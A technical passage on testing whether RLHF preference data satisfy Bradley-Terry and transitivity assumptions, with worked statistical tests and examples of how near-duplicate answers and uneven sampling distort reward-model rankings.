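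The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found this pattern in a task with right answers. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates picked each half the time when comparing them. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. If the two equal rectangles have the same score, the larger one should beat both at the same rate, whatever curve converts score differences into win rates. The results therefore rule out any model that gives each item one score and treats all comparisons as equally noisy, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's standard model.

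Violations of strong transitivity are common. In a snack experiment reanalysed in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026), people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for the last pair, and Bradley-Terry requires 88%. The data pool choices across people, so differences in taste could also explain the result. A 1992 review cited by He and Natenzon found frequent violations of the strong condition in choice experiments, but only a few of the weak and moderate ones. Comparisons of long answers that differ in several ways seem at least as likely to violate the strong condition as comparisons of snacks.

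In the rectangle and snack examples, moderate transitivity survives. It allows some comparisons to be harder than others, provided that the difficulty $d$ obeys the triangle inequality, so that A and C can't be harder to compare than A–B and B–C put together. The strength of a preference is then the score gap divided by $d$. If that strength is at least $s$ for both A over B and B over C, then

$$r(A) - r(C) \ge s\,(d_{AB} + d_{BC}) \ge s\,d_{AC},$$

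so the preference for A over C also has strength at least $s$.

Si gives an example that fails even moderate transitivity, in which A beats B with probability 0.90, B beats C with probability 0.90, and A beats C with probability 0.60. This could happen if a person finds A and C very hard to compare directly but can easily compare each with B. The example still satisfies weak transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time. He and Natenzon measure the difference between the two conditions by counting the possible orders of the choice probabilities from largest to smallest. With three options, moderate transitivity permits two thirds of the orders that weak transitivity permits. The fraction drops below a quarter with four options and below one seventeenth with five.

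If weak transitivity fails, the majorities form a cycle and no ranking can agree with all of them. Tversky's 1969 experiment is the classic search for such cycles in individuals. A pool of raters can also produce a cycle, even if each rater's preferences are consistent. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) find much intransitivity in professional matches of the video game StarCraft II, where strategies can counter one another. In their best predictive model, over 70% of player triples violate a condition close to strong transitivity. These violations need not be majority cycles, and because the count includes violations of any size, some may be estimation error.

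### What a ranking needs

For a ranking that agrees with every majority to exist, weak transitivity is enough. Finding it with a Bradley-Terry fit can take more. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the fit ranks B first even though A wins both of its pairings. The logistic curve is not to blame, because simply counting wins gives the same order. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. (A developer who can estimate every pair well could read the correct ranking directly from the majorities.)

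Strong transitivity prevents this reversal when every pair has the same number of labels. If A ranks above B, then A does at least as well as B against any third response, so A's total wins can't be lower than B's. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that ordering items by wins recovers the underlying order across this class of models. A Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data also orders responses by total wins, so it gets the order right even when the logistic curve is wrong.

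RLHF data are rarely balanced, and when pairs are missing, even strong transitivity does not guarantee that the model recovers the true order. Suppose four responses have the true order A, B, C, D. Each beats the next 90% of the time, A beats C and B beats D 91% of the time, and A beats D 92% of the time, so strong transitivity holds. If raters judge only A–D, B–C and C–D, the fitted log-odds are 2.4 for A over D, 2.2 for B over C and 2.2 for C over D. The last two add up to 4.4 for B over D, so the model ranks B above A. It predicts that B beats A 88% of the time, when B loses 90% of the time. Because the three pairs form no loop, the model fits them exactly, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

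This mistake comes from adding log-odds that aren't additive. A method that doesn't assume the logistic form could avoid it, given enough comparisons. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that estimating the choice probabilities under strong transitivity alone is about as statistically efficient as under Bradley-Terry, but the best estimator is hard to compute.

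### Order and magnitude in a reward model

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. If a developer samples ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, replacing the true reward with any increasing function of it wouldn't change the choice. They say the same of contextual bandits, problems in which a system chooses one action for each situation and receives a reward. These uses don't require predicting how often each response wins, which is harder than predicting which one is better.

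One proposed alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison from that response alone. Its log-odds serve as the reward. This resembles counting wins, so strong transitivity should be enough for the classifier to find the right order if all responses face similar opponents. It could rank responses incorrectly if some mostly face weak opponents.

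The general argument is sound, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover typical RLHF labels. The theorem assumes that raters choose correctly more often as the true gap between two responses grows, which allows curves other than the logistic. It also requires the learned model to match more than 85% of the labels. At InstructGPT's rater agreement rate of 72.6%, a model can match at most about 84%, even in the best case, where all pairs have the same gap. A reward model could still learn the right order from such data, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

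When training maximizes average reward, the order of the answers is also not enough to determine which policy it favors. Suppose the answers rank A, B, C from best to worst, and one policy always gives B while another gives A half the time and C the other half. The first policy has the higher average reward if the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0, but the second does if they are 2, 0.5 and 0. A policy that can always give A avoids this problem, but a language model handles many prompts at once and may have to accept worse answers to some in exchange for better answers to others.

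Standard RLHF training also penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the size of every score gap affects the policy. If the product rule fails, the labels don't determine that size. In the triple where every probability is 0.90, the direct comparison of A with C implies a gap of 2.2, but adding the gaps between A and B and between B and C gives 4.4. With $\beta = 1$, the first gap would multiply the odds of producing A instead of C by 9, and the second would multiply them by 81.

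## How to test a preference dataset for those patterns

Testing begins with a count of the restrictions that the Bradley-Terry model places on the data. Bradley's formula, given earlier, covers only data in which raters compared every pair. For a count that works on any dataset, draw a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that raters compared. The number of independent checks is

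$$\text{checks} = \text{compared pairs} - \text{responses} + \text{connected groups},$$

where a connected group is a set of responses that comparisons link together. Each check corresponds to a loop around which the log-odds have to sum to zero.

With one pair per prompt, each prompt contributes 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 checks, so even a hundred thousand such prompts contribute none. Four responses with all six pairs compared give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The number of checks also depends on which pairs are compared. If raters compare each of four responses only with a fixed reference answer, there are four pairs, five responses and no checks. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that its test statistic is exactly zero when the comparisons contain no loop, so the test can't detect any violation, however large. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce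 Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) points out that a pair nobody compared can't be tested either, because any choice probability for it is consistent with the data.

The count assumes that raters judged each pair separately. Pairs taken from one person's ranking can't be used to test for cycles because they can never form one. A rater whose separate choices would form a cycle has to abandon one of those choices to produce a ranking, which hides the violation.

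Pooling many people's rankings makes some of these checks possible again, but it limits how strong a cycle can be. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares of rankings that agree with each statement must add up to between 1 and 2. If each response beats the next at the same rate around the cycle, that rate can't exceed two thirds. The cyclic triple described earlier, with its 95% majorities, could only come from separate judgements of pairs.

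### How many votes a check needs

If $n$ raters judge a pair independently and the choice probability is $p$, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about $1/[np(1-p)]$. The variance of an estimated cycle sum $S$ is the total of these variances around the loop:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) \approx \sum_{\text{pairs in loop}} \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}, \qquad z = \frac{S}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(S)}}.$$

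A $z$ beyond ±1.96 rejects the product rule at the 5% level. (The log-odds are infinite when every rater picks the same response, so Xing adds half a vote to each side before computing them.)

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 59% of the time. The log-odds are 0.376 for each pair, so the true cycle sum is 1.13. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error is 0.35 and the expected $z$ is 3.2, so the test would detect the violation about 89% of the time. With 20 votes per pair, the expected $z$ is 1.4 and the test would detect it about 30% of the time.

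The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the cycle sum. An 80% chance of detecting this violation takes about 77 votes per pair, but a cycle sum of 0.5 would take about 380. Lopsided pairs also need more votes. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, detecting a cycle sum of 1 takes about 420 votes per pair, compared with about 100 when all three splits are near even.

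Concentrating votes on a few pairs also wastes them. In the 59% example, 1,000 votes on each of two pairs and 20 on the third would give an expected $z$ of only 2.4, less than a total of 300 votes split equally among the three pairs would give.

A developer who can't collect 100 votes per pair could use many triples instead. For example, 50 prompts with three responses each and 20 votes per pair would require 3,000 votes. Each triple would be weak evidence alone, but the sum of the 50 squared $z$ values would average about 50 if the model held, and about 153 if every triple had a cycle sum of 1.13. The usual 5% cut-off is 67.5, although with so few votes per pair it would be safer to find the cut-off by simulation. Squaring keeps cycles in opposite directions from cancelling out, which matters because the labels A, B and C are arbitrary for each prompt.

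This approach doesn't work with a single vote per pair, because the only test left is to count cyclic label triples, which misses many violations. Collecting repeated judgements of the same pairs is therefore more useful for this purpose than adding new prompts.

### Tests of the Bradley-Terry model

For a dataset with several checks, the most familiar test compares two fits. One is the Bradley-Terry fit, with one free score for each response. The other is the saturated model, which simply gives each pair its observed share of votes. If $\hat p$ is the observed share and $\tilde p$ the Bradley-Terry prediction, the deviance is

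$$G = 2\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\left[\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{\tilde p} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-\tilde p}\right].$$

The null hypothesis is that some set of scores produced the votes. If it is true and every pair has plenty of votes, $G$ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are checks.

When votes are scarce, a parametric bootstrap gives a better cut-off. The developer fits the Bradley-Terry model and uses its probabilities to simulate new votes, keeping the number of votes on each pair the same. The developer then refits the model to the simulated votes and records the deviance. After a few thousand repetitions of the simulation and refit, the p-value is the share of simulated deviances at least as large as the real one. Xing used 2,000 repetitions to test votes from Chatbot Arena.

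The deviance test's main weakness is that it tests for every possible violation at once. With 100 votes per pair, it would detect the 59% cycle 89% of the time in a dataset with one check, but only about 28% of the time in a dataset with 43 checks if the other 42 held. A significant deviance also doesn't show which responses are responsible.

Another approach measures how much of the variation in the log-odds is cyclic. It uses the Hodge decomposition, which splits the observed log-odds into two parts:

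$$\ell = \ell^{\text{pot}} + \ell^{\text{cyc}}.$$

The first part consists of score differences, fitted to the observed log-odds $\ell$ by weighted least squares. The second part, $\ell^{\text{cyc}}$, is the remainder, which no scores can represent. The cyclic share is $\|\ell^{\text{cyc}}\|^2 / \|\ell\|^2$, where both norms weight each pair by its share of the votes. For three responses with equal votes on each pair, the cyclic part on each pair is one third of the cycle sum.

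The null hypothesis is again that the cyclic part is zero, but the share has no fixed cut-off. Sampling noise always creates some cyclic variation, and this noise makes up a larger share when the responses have similar scores. A share of 5% could be a clear violation in one dataset and less than the expected noise in another, so this test needs a bootstrap too. Its advantage is that it measures the size of the violation. Xing proves that when preferences are weak, the best possible scores lose about $\tfrac18\|\ell^{\text{cyc}}\|^2$ nats of information per comparison relative to the saturated model (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

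Makur and Singh designed their test for large collections of items with few comparisons per pair. They imagine a random walk that moves from one item to another at a rate proportional to how often the second beats the first. Let $\pi_i$ be the long-run share of time spent at item $i$. Under Bradley-Terry, this share is proportional to $e^{r(i)}$, so the probability $p_{ij}$ that $j$ beats $i$ has to satisfy

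$$(\pi_i + \pi_j)\,p_{ij} = \pi_j.$$

The test estimates the shares from the data and adds up the squared differences between the two sides over all compared pairs. The square of a noisy estimate is too large on average, so the test replaces the square of the observed win rate with $Z(Z-1)/[k(k-1)]$, where $Z$ is the number of wins in $k$ comparisons. This is correct on average but requires at least two comparisons per pair, so the test excludes pairs with only one.

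The alternative hypothesis is that the probabilities are at least some distance $\epsilon$ from every Bradley-Terry model. "Minimax" means that the guarantee covers the worst case under each hypothesis. With $n$ items, $k$ comparisons per pair and every pair compared, the smallest detectable $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, and Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Doubling the number of items therefore helps as much as doubling the votes per pair. This result is more useful for a chatbot leaderboard than for RLHF data, because the theory assumes one well-connected network of comparisons, not thousands of separate prompts with four responses each. The theory also doesn't give the exact cut-off for the test statistic, so in their experiments Makur and Singh set it with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to see how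 large the statistic gets by chance.

Singh and Davidov's test is for graded comparisons, in which raters indicate how much better one response is. Its null hypothesis is that the average rating for each pair equals a difference between two scores. The statistic is

$$R = \sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\big[\bar Y_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\big]^2,$$

where $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the average rating and $\hat\mu$ are the least-squares scores. The number of squared normal terms in its null distribution is the number of checks.

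This test is much more powerful than the traditional count of cycles among majorities. In one simulation there were 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples. The traditional count detected the problem 7.8% of the time. Counting the triples with a significant cycle sum in their average ratings raised this to 49.6%, and Singh and Davidov's test reached 81.8%. When most pairs had only a few comparisons, though, including them all drowned out the signal. With one cyclic triple among the better-sampled pairs, the full test detected it 10.7% of the time, whereas a version restricted to pairs with at least ten comparisons detected it 67.8% of the time. (The choice of which pairs to keep should depend on the number of votes, not on how they turned out.)

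This test can reject the null hypothesis simply because the rating scale is bounded. If raters score comparisons from −3 to 3, and A beats B by an average of 2 and B beats C by an average of 2, the null hypothesis requires A to beat C by an average of 4, which is off the scale. For binary choices, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing the score difference in the formula with the Bradley-Terry probability. They report that this works well in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it ignores the fact that the data are binary. The deviance test seems a better default for such choices.

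### Tests of weak transitivity

A developer who only needs a ranking might care more about weak transitivity than about the product rule. The usual test takes weak transitivity as its null hypothesis and checks whether the votes are improbable under every set of choice probabilities that satisfies it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) cites a likelihood-ratio test of this kind that Iverson and Falmagne developed in 1985. Its statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the saturated model and the best-fitting weakly transitive one. The statistic is zero whenever the observed majorities form a ranking, however few votes there are, so the test can provide evidence against weak transitivity but not for it.

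Toyoda reverses the hypotheses by taking as the null that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting it is positive evidence that a ranking exists. For three responses, the statistic uses the observed shares in one direction around the loop (A over B, B over C and C over A). Weak transitivity fails when the three true probabilities are all at least one half or all at most one half, unless all three equal exactly one half. The statistic measures how far the observed shares are from the nearer of these two cases.

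For a share $x$ on the wrong side of one half, the cost of moving it to one half is

$$D(x) = 2n\big[x\log(2x) + (1-x)\log(2-2x)\big].$$

For three responses, Toyoda's statistic is the smaller of the total penalty for raising all shares below one half to that level and the total penalty for lowering all shares above one half to that level. With more than three responses, it is the smallest value over all triples. The test rejects at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 4.23.

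That cut-off stays the same however many responses there are. Testing many triples usually requires a stricter threshold, but this test rejects only if every triple passes, so a single intransitive triple makes a false rejection unlikely. This requirement reduces the test's power, since one near-even pair can prevent rejection for the whole dataset. The test also requires independent votes, the same number of votes on every pair, and no missing pairs. Toyoda leaves uneven and incomplete designs for future work, so the test can't be used on most existing preference datasets unless the developer collects new votes.

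An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues also takes the failure of weak transitivity as its null hypothesis, but it assumes that no choice probability is too close to one half. This assumption matters because even splits are common in preference data. In Toyoda's simulations with two exactly even pairs, the older test's false-rejection rate rose well above 5% as votes accumulated, while the new test's stayed near 5%. However, the older test was generally more powerful when every pair split 55–45, and the new test reached high power faster only at 65–35.

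### Two worked datasets

Two hypothetical datasets each have 100 votes on each of three pairs. In both, A beats B 70–30 and B beats C 70–30, but A beats C 80–20 in one dataset and 55–45 in the other.

| | A over C: 80% | A over C: 55% | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle sum | 0.31 | 1.49 | |
| z | 0.8 | 4.1 | ±1.96 |
| Deviance | 0.6 | 17.0 | 3.84 |
| Cyclic share | 1% | 50% | By simulation |
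| Toyoda's statistic | 32.9 | 1.0 | 4.23 |

In the 80% dataset, the log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39, so the cycle sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.39 = 0.31. Its standard error is 0.40, so $z$ is 0.8 and the votes are consistent with Bradley-Terry. For Toyoda's statistic, the shares around the loop are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.20. Raising the last share to one half gives 38.5, and lowering the first two to one half gives a total of 32.9. The smaller value is far above 4.23, so the test affirms weak transitivity.

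In the 55% dataset, the cycle sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.20 = 1.49, with a standard error of 0.37. The $z$ of 4.1 rejects Bradley-Terry, as does the deviance. The cyclic share of 50% is far more than the 5% or so that noise would produce with this many votes. But the majorities still give the order A, B, C. The shares around the loop are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.45, and raising 0.45 to one half gives a deviance of only 1.0. Toyoda's test therefore doesn't affirm weak transitivity. With the same shares, it would need 423 votes per pair to do so.

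The usual test takes weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, and its statistic is zero in both datasets. The test therefore doesn't distinguish them, although one set of votes strongly supports the ranking and the other leaves open whether C beats A.

Rejecting Bradley-Terry for the 55% dataset doesn't mean the model's ranking is wrong either. The fitted model gives the order A, B, C, but its predicted win rates are about 12 percentage points off for every pair: 58% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 67% for A over C.

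### Ways to misread a result

Bradley-Terry may still fail in the 80% dataset. The 95% confidence interval for its cycle sum runs from −0.47 to 1.09, and the upper end is nearly as large as the violation in the 59% example. A developer who wants evidence that the model is close enough should choose a tolerance in advance, such as a cycle sum within ±0.5, and check that the whole interval lies inside it. With splits like these, that would take at least 243 votes per pair, even if the estimated cycle sum were exactly zero.

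These calculations all treat votes as independent, but they often aren't when each rater contributes many. Suppose the 100 votes on a pair come from 20 raters who each judged it five times, and a rater's repeated votes have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be with independent votes. If this applies to every pair, a calculated $z$ of 3.2 falls to about 1.9 and is no longer significant.

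Clustering can also make the test too cautious. If each rater judges A–B, B–C and A–C once and always follows a personal ranking, their three votes partly cancel in the cycle sum. When all rankings are equally common, the true variance is only a third of what the formula gives. The safest approach is to estimate the standard error by resampling raters, keeping all of each person's votes together. The parametric bootstrap described above doesn't fix the problem, because it simulates independent votes. Even with a correct standard error, the test can only show that the pooled votes break the product rule, which can happen when no individual rater breaks it.

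Testing triples one at a time produces false alarms. Ten responses, all compared with one another, form 120 triples, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if Bradley-Terry held. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would raise the required $z$ from 1.96 to about 3.5. But because the triples share pairs, they provide only 36 independent checks, so it is better to begin with one overall test, such as the deviance. If that test rejects Bradley-Terry, a developer can find the triples that violate it most and collect new votes on them to see whether the violations recur.

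Basketball results suggest why the new votes are needed. Singh and Davidov's overall test rejected the additive model in all nine NBA seasons they studied. They then used raw win rates to flag the teams in cyclic triples, which included 12 of the 30 teams in the 2023–24 season. A flagged team had a 51% chance of being flagged again the next season, compared with 39% for an unflagged team. The list of flagged teams was therefore much less dependable than the finding that the additive model didn't fit.

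A reward network's poor predictions can also look like a failure of Bradley-Terry. The network infers each score from the text, so it may miss the right scores even when they exist. To separate the two problems, a developer can fit one free score per response to the same votes, without a network, and compare three average losses.

In the 80% dataset, the saturated model's loss is 0.574 nats per vote and the free scores' loss is 0.575. If a reward network's loss on the same votes were 0.62, almost all of the excess over the saturated model would come from the network. In the 55% dataset, the saturated model's loss is 0.637 but the free scores' loss is 0.665, and no network that gives each response a single score could do better under the Bradley-Terry formula. Predicting 50–50 for every pair would give a loss of 0.693, so the free scores capture only about half of the information in the votes.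 This comparison isn't possible on data with one pair per prompt, because the free scores always fit as well as the saturated model.

### Using response times to tell noise from intransitivity

Even a strong majority cycle in one person's repeated choices doesn't prove that the person has intransitive preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives an example. Someone values three options at 3, 2 and 1, and each comparison adds random noise to the difference in value. The noise averages zero but can be lopsided. When the person compares the best option with the worst, the noise is +6 a third of the time and −3 the rest of the time. The true difference is 2, so the worst option wins whenever the noise is −3. With milder lopsided noise on the other two pairs, the best option beats the middle one and the middle one beats the worst, each two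 thirds of the time, so the choices form a cycle even though the values are transitive.

Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. In the example, the best option wins by a margin of 8 and the worst by a margin of 1, so the worst option's wins would be frequent but slow, a sign that they come from noise. If its wins were both more frequent than the best option's and at least as fast, the average margin would have to be in its favour, whatever the shape of the noise. When response times and choice shares identify a preference in this way for every pair in a cycle, noise cannot explain the cycle.

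Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people repeatedly chose between lotteries. As a rough first screen, they classified a person's decision as fast if its average response time was no longer than that person's median. A cycle caused by noise should usually include at least one slow decision, because noise reverses a preference most easily when the options are close in value, and such decisions tend to be slow. In one experiment, participants violated weak transitivity in an average of 19.5 out of 95 possible cycles, and 54% of those violations involved only fast decisions. In the other, the average was 47.2 out of 306, and 90% of violations involved only fast decisions.

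Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' full method, which requires a revealed preference for every pair, gave lower figures. The January 2023 version of their paper reports that 19% and 14% of the cycles with revealed preferences were genuinely intransitive. These percentages have a different denominator from those in the rough screen, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Still, they are good evidence that some people's lottery preferences are truly cyclic. In the most common pattern, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, then gave up a large chance of winning for a much larger prize.

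This method would need RLHF data in which the same person judged the same pairs many times and each judgement was timed. The times would also need adjusting for the length of the responses, since two long answers take a while to read even when one is obviously better. A fast choice might also be a careless one. The method assumes that speed reflects the strength of a preference, which is more plausible for a short description of a lottery than for two pages of code.

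### What the fitted scores become when the model fails

A Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted when the product rule fails. As long as comparisons connect the responses and no choice probability is 0 or 1, the loss has a unique minimum, up to a constant added to every score, and more votes bring the fit closer to it. Xing shows that when preferences are weak, the scores at this minimum are approximately those in the potential part of the Hodge decomposition. The fit keeps the differences that scores can represent and discards the cyclic part.

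Xing's example of uneven attention, in which every majority is right but the fitted order is wrong, makes the mechanism visible. For a small number $\epsilon$, the log-odds are $\epsilon$ for A over B, $\epsilon$ for A over C and $5\epsilon$ for B over C. Set C's score to zero and call the scores of A and B $x$ and $y$. With equal votes on all three pairs, the conditions for the minimum are approximately

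$$2x - y = 2\epsilon, \qquad 2y - x = 4\epsilon,$$

which give $x = \tfrac{8}{3}\epsilon$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}\epsilon$, so B ranks above A.

The cycle sum is $\epsilon + 5\epsilon - \epsilon = 5\epsilon$. The fit makes it zero by subtracting a third of it, $\tfrac53\epsilon$, from each step around the loop. B still leads C, but A's lead over B falls from $\epsilon$ to $-\tfrac23\epsilon$, so the fit ranks B above A. When the three pairs are sampled equally and preferences are fairly weak, the fit reverses a pair's order whenever the pair's log-odds in the direction of the cycle are positive but less than a third of the cycle sum.

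The reversal also occurs with larger preferences. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, which produces the 60% and 88% majorities quoted earlier, solving the equations exactly gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A 53% of the time. Collecting more votes per pair would make the estimates of these wrong scores more precise but wouldn't correct the reversal.

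Changing how the votes are distributed can reverse the order again. The fit makes smaller corrections to pairs with more votes, because errors on those pairs add more to the loss. If A–B receives $w$ times as many votes as each of the other two pairs, the fitted gap between A and B is approximately

$$x - y = \frac{w-2}{w+\tfrac12}\,\epsilon.$$

At $w = 1$ this is the $-\tfrac23\epsilon$ found above, and at $w = 4$ it is about $+0.44\epsilon$. Two developers who sample the same raters' preferences could therefore train reward models that rank different responses highest, just because one developer collected more comparisons of A with B.

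## When the other options or the presentation change a choice

The tests so far use choices between two responses. Even if those choices satisfy the product rule on every loop, people may choose differently between A and B when they can also see C, or when B appears first. These changes are called context effects, and a model with one fixed score per response cannot represent them.

### Luce's choice axiom

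R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom links the choices people make from a menu to the choices they make from part of it. Let $S$ be a menu, $T$ a smaller menu inside it, and A an option in $T$. In the form that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, give, the axiom is

$$P_S(A) = P_T(A)\sum_{k \in T} P_S(k).$$

Suppose 60% of raters who see A, B and C choose A or B, and raters choose A over B 65% of the time when shown only those two. The axiom then implies that, when raters see all three, 39% choose A, 21% choose B and 40% choose C.

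Take $T$ to be the pair A and B, write the equation for each of them, and divide one by the other:

$$\frac{P_S(A)}{P_S(B)} = \frac{P_{\{A,B\}}(A)}{P_{\{A,B\}}(B)}.$$

The odds between A and B are therefore the same in every menu that contains both, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) condition introduced earlier. Luce's formula for choice shares also follows, with $r(i)$ equal to the logarithm of option $i$'s share when every option is available. For two options, Luce's formula is the Bradley-Terry formula.

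Data on pairs alone can test the product rule, but they can't test the axiom, because the only smaller menus inside a pair are single options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the product rule to any mixture of menus. Around every loop of overlapping menus, the product of the choice probabilities in one direction must equal the product in the other.

Asking raters to pick a favourite from a larger menu can make an otherwise untestable dataset testable. If raters only compare A, B and C with a reference answer D, the pairs form no loop, so the model can fit any result. Suppose A beats D 70% of the time and B beats D 60% of the time. The odds are 7/3 and 3/2, so under the model A must be chosen about 1.56 times as often as B from any menu that contains both. If the developer also asks for a favourite among A, B and C, and raters choose B more often than A, no scores can explain the data.

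### Arrow's condition of the same name

Kenneth Arrow used "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean that a group's choice between A and B should depend only on how each member ranks A against B. This is a condition on voting rules, whereas Luce's condition describes how people choose. Papers on RLHF use both conditions.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use Arrow's sense of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their example, two people prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red. When green becomes available, the first two people rank it between red and blue, and the other three rank it last. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but counting wins over all pairs now gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley-Terry fit to balanced data ranks options by total wins, so adding green moves red from second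 place to first, ahead of blue.

In this example, two people choose red and three choose blue whether or not green is on the menu, so Luce's odds between red and blue don't change. The reversal comes entirely from how the fit combines their preferences. RLHF therefore assumes IIA in Luce's sense but violates it in Arrow's. From here on, IIA means Luce's condition.

### Near-duplicates

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu published an objection to Luce's axiom based on near-duplicates. Suppose a listener is offered a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors, and is equally likely to choose either recording from any pair. All three scores are then equal, so the axiom predicts that each recording gets a third of the choices. Adding the second Beethoven recording would therefore lower Debussy's share from 1/2 to 1/3, even though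 it nearly duplicates the first.

More plausibly, the listener first decides between composers, so Debussy keeps about half of the choices and each Beethoven recording gets a quarter. The odds of Debussy over the original Beethoven recording would then rise from 1 to 2. Every pair still splits 50–50, as Bradley-Terry predicts for equal scores, so the violation appears only when all three recordings are offered together.

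In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) adapt this example to text. The possible messages are three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should get half of the choices whether or not "feline" is available. But if all three messages have equal scores, Luce's formula gives "dog" only a third. They argue that preferences over text generally violate IIA, because almost any message has near-equivalents.

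They show how this can reward the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and they choose from two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% of the choices each, while the third gets 40%. Fitting Luce's formula to these choices gives the third answer a score 0.29 higher than the others. If raters had compared it with either popular answer alone, it would have scored 0.41 lower than that answer.

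Xu and colleagues derive the condition for this reversal in general. Suppose a language model writes the popular kind of answer with probability $\zeta$, and each menu contains $K$ independently sampled answers. As the data grow, training leads to the unpopular kind if the share of raters who like the popular kind is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average share of places that popular answers fill in menus containing both kinds. Popular answers get the higher score only if their share of the choices exceeds their share of the places. With two answers per menu, the threshold is always one half, so the answers most people prefer score higher. With four answers and $\zeta = 0.8$, the threshold rises to 66%, so answers that 60% of people prefer get the lower score. Xu and colleagues call this incentive perverse because it favours responses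 at odds with people's preferences. The reversal is more likely when a model already writes mostly popular answers, because those answers split their supporters' votes.

In their experiment, the menus contained answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Some menus were pairs with one answer from each model, and others had three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both cases. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, but one trained on the menus of four did worse than chance. In those menus, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

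GPT-4 made all of the choices, following an instruction to prefer concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones otherwise, so the experiment isn't evidence about human raters. It shows what happens to a reward model if near-duplicate responses divide the choices of the raters who favor them. Whether people's choices among real responses follow this pattern, and how strongly, would have to be measured.

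Duplicate options distort the inferred scores only when some options are duplicated more than others. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, considers someone offered coffee, tea and milk, and then the same number of identical cups of each. The chance of choosing coffee should stay the same, as it does under Luce's axiom. With two answers from each model in the Oppenheimer experiment, the shares would be about 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, which imply the same score gap as the pairwise comparisons.

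The result also depends on how a developer turns a menu into pairs. In the 60–40 example, full rankings would put each popular answer above the unpopular one 60% of the time, so the resulting pairs give the right order. The InstructGPT researchers converted their rankings into pairs this way. If the developer instead records only each rater's favourite and counts it as beating every other option, the unpopular answer beats a given popular one in 40 records for every 30 it loses, or 57% of the time, so the pairs again rank the unpopular answer higher.

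Some training methods can fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of preferences in a population, scores each response by its log-probability. If each popular phrasing beats each unpopular one 60% of the time, the language model learns to make each popular phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. With 10 popular phrasings and 100 unpopular ones, the popular phrasings together get only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. The raters' choices fit Bradley-Terry exactly here, so the problem comes from the training method rather than the data.

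### Similarity, attraction and compromise

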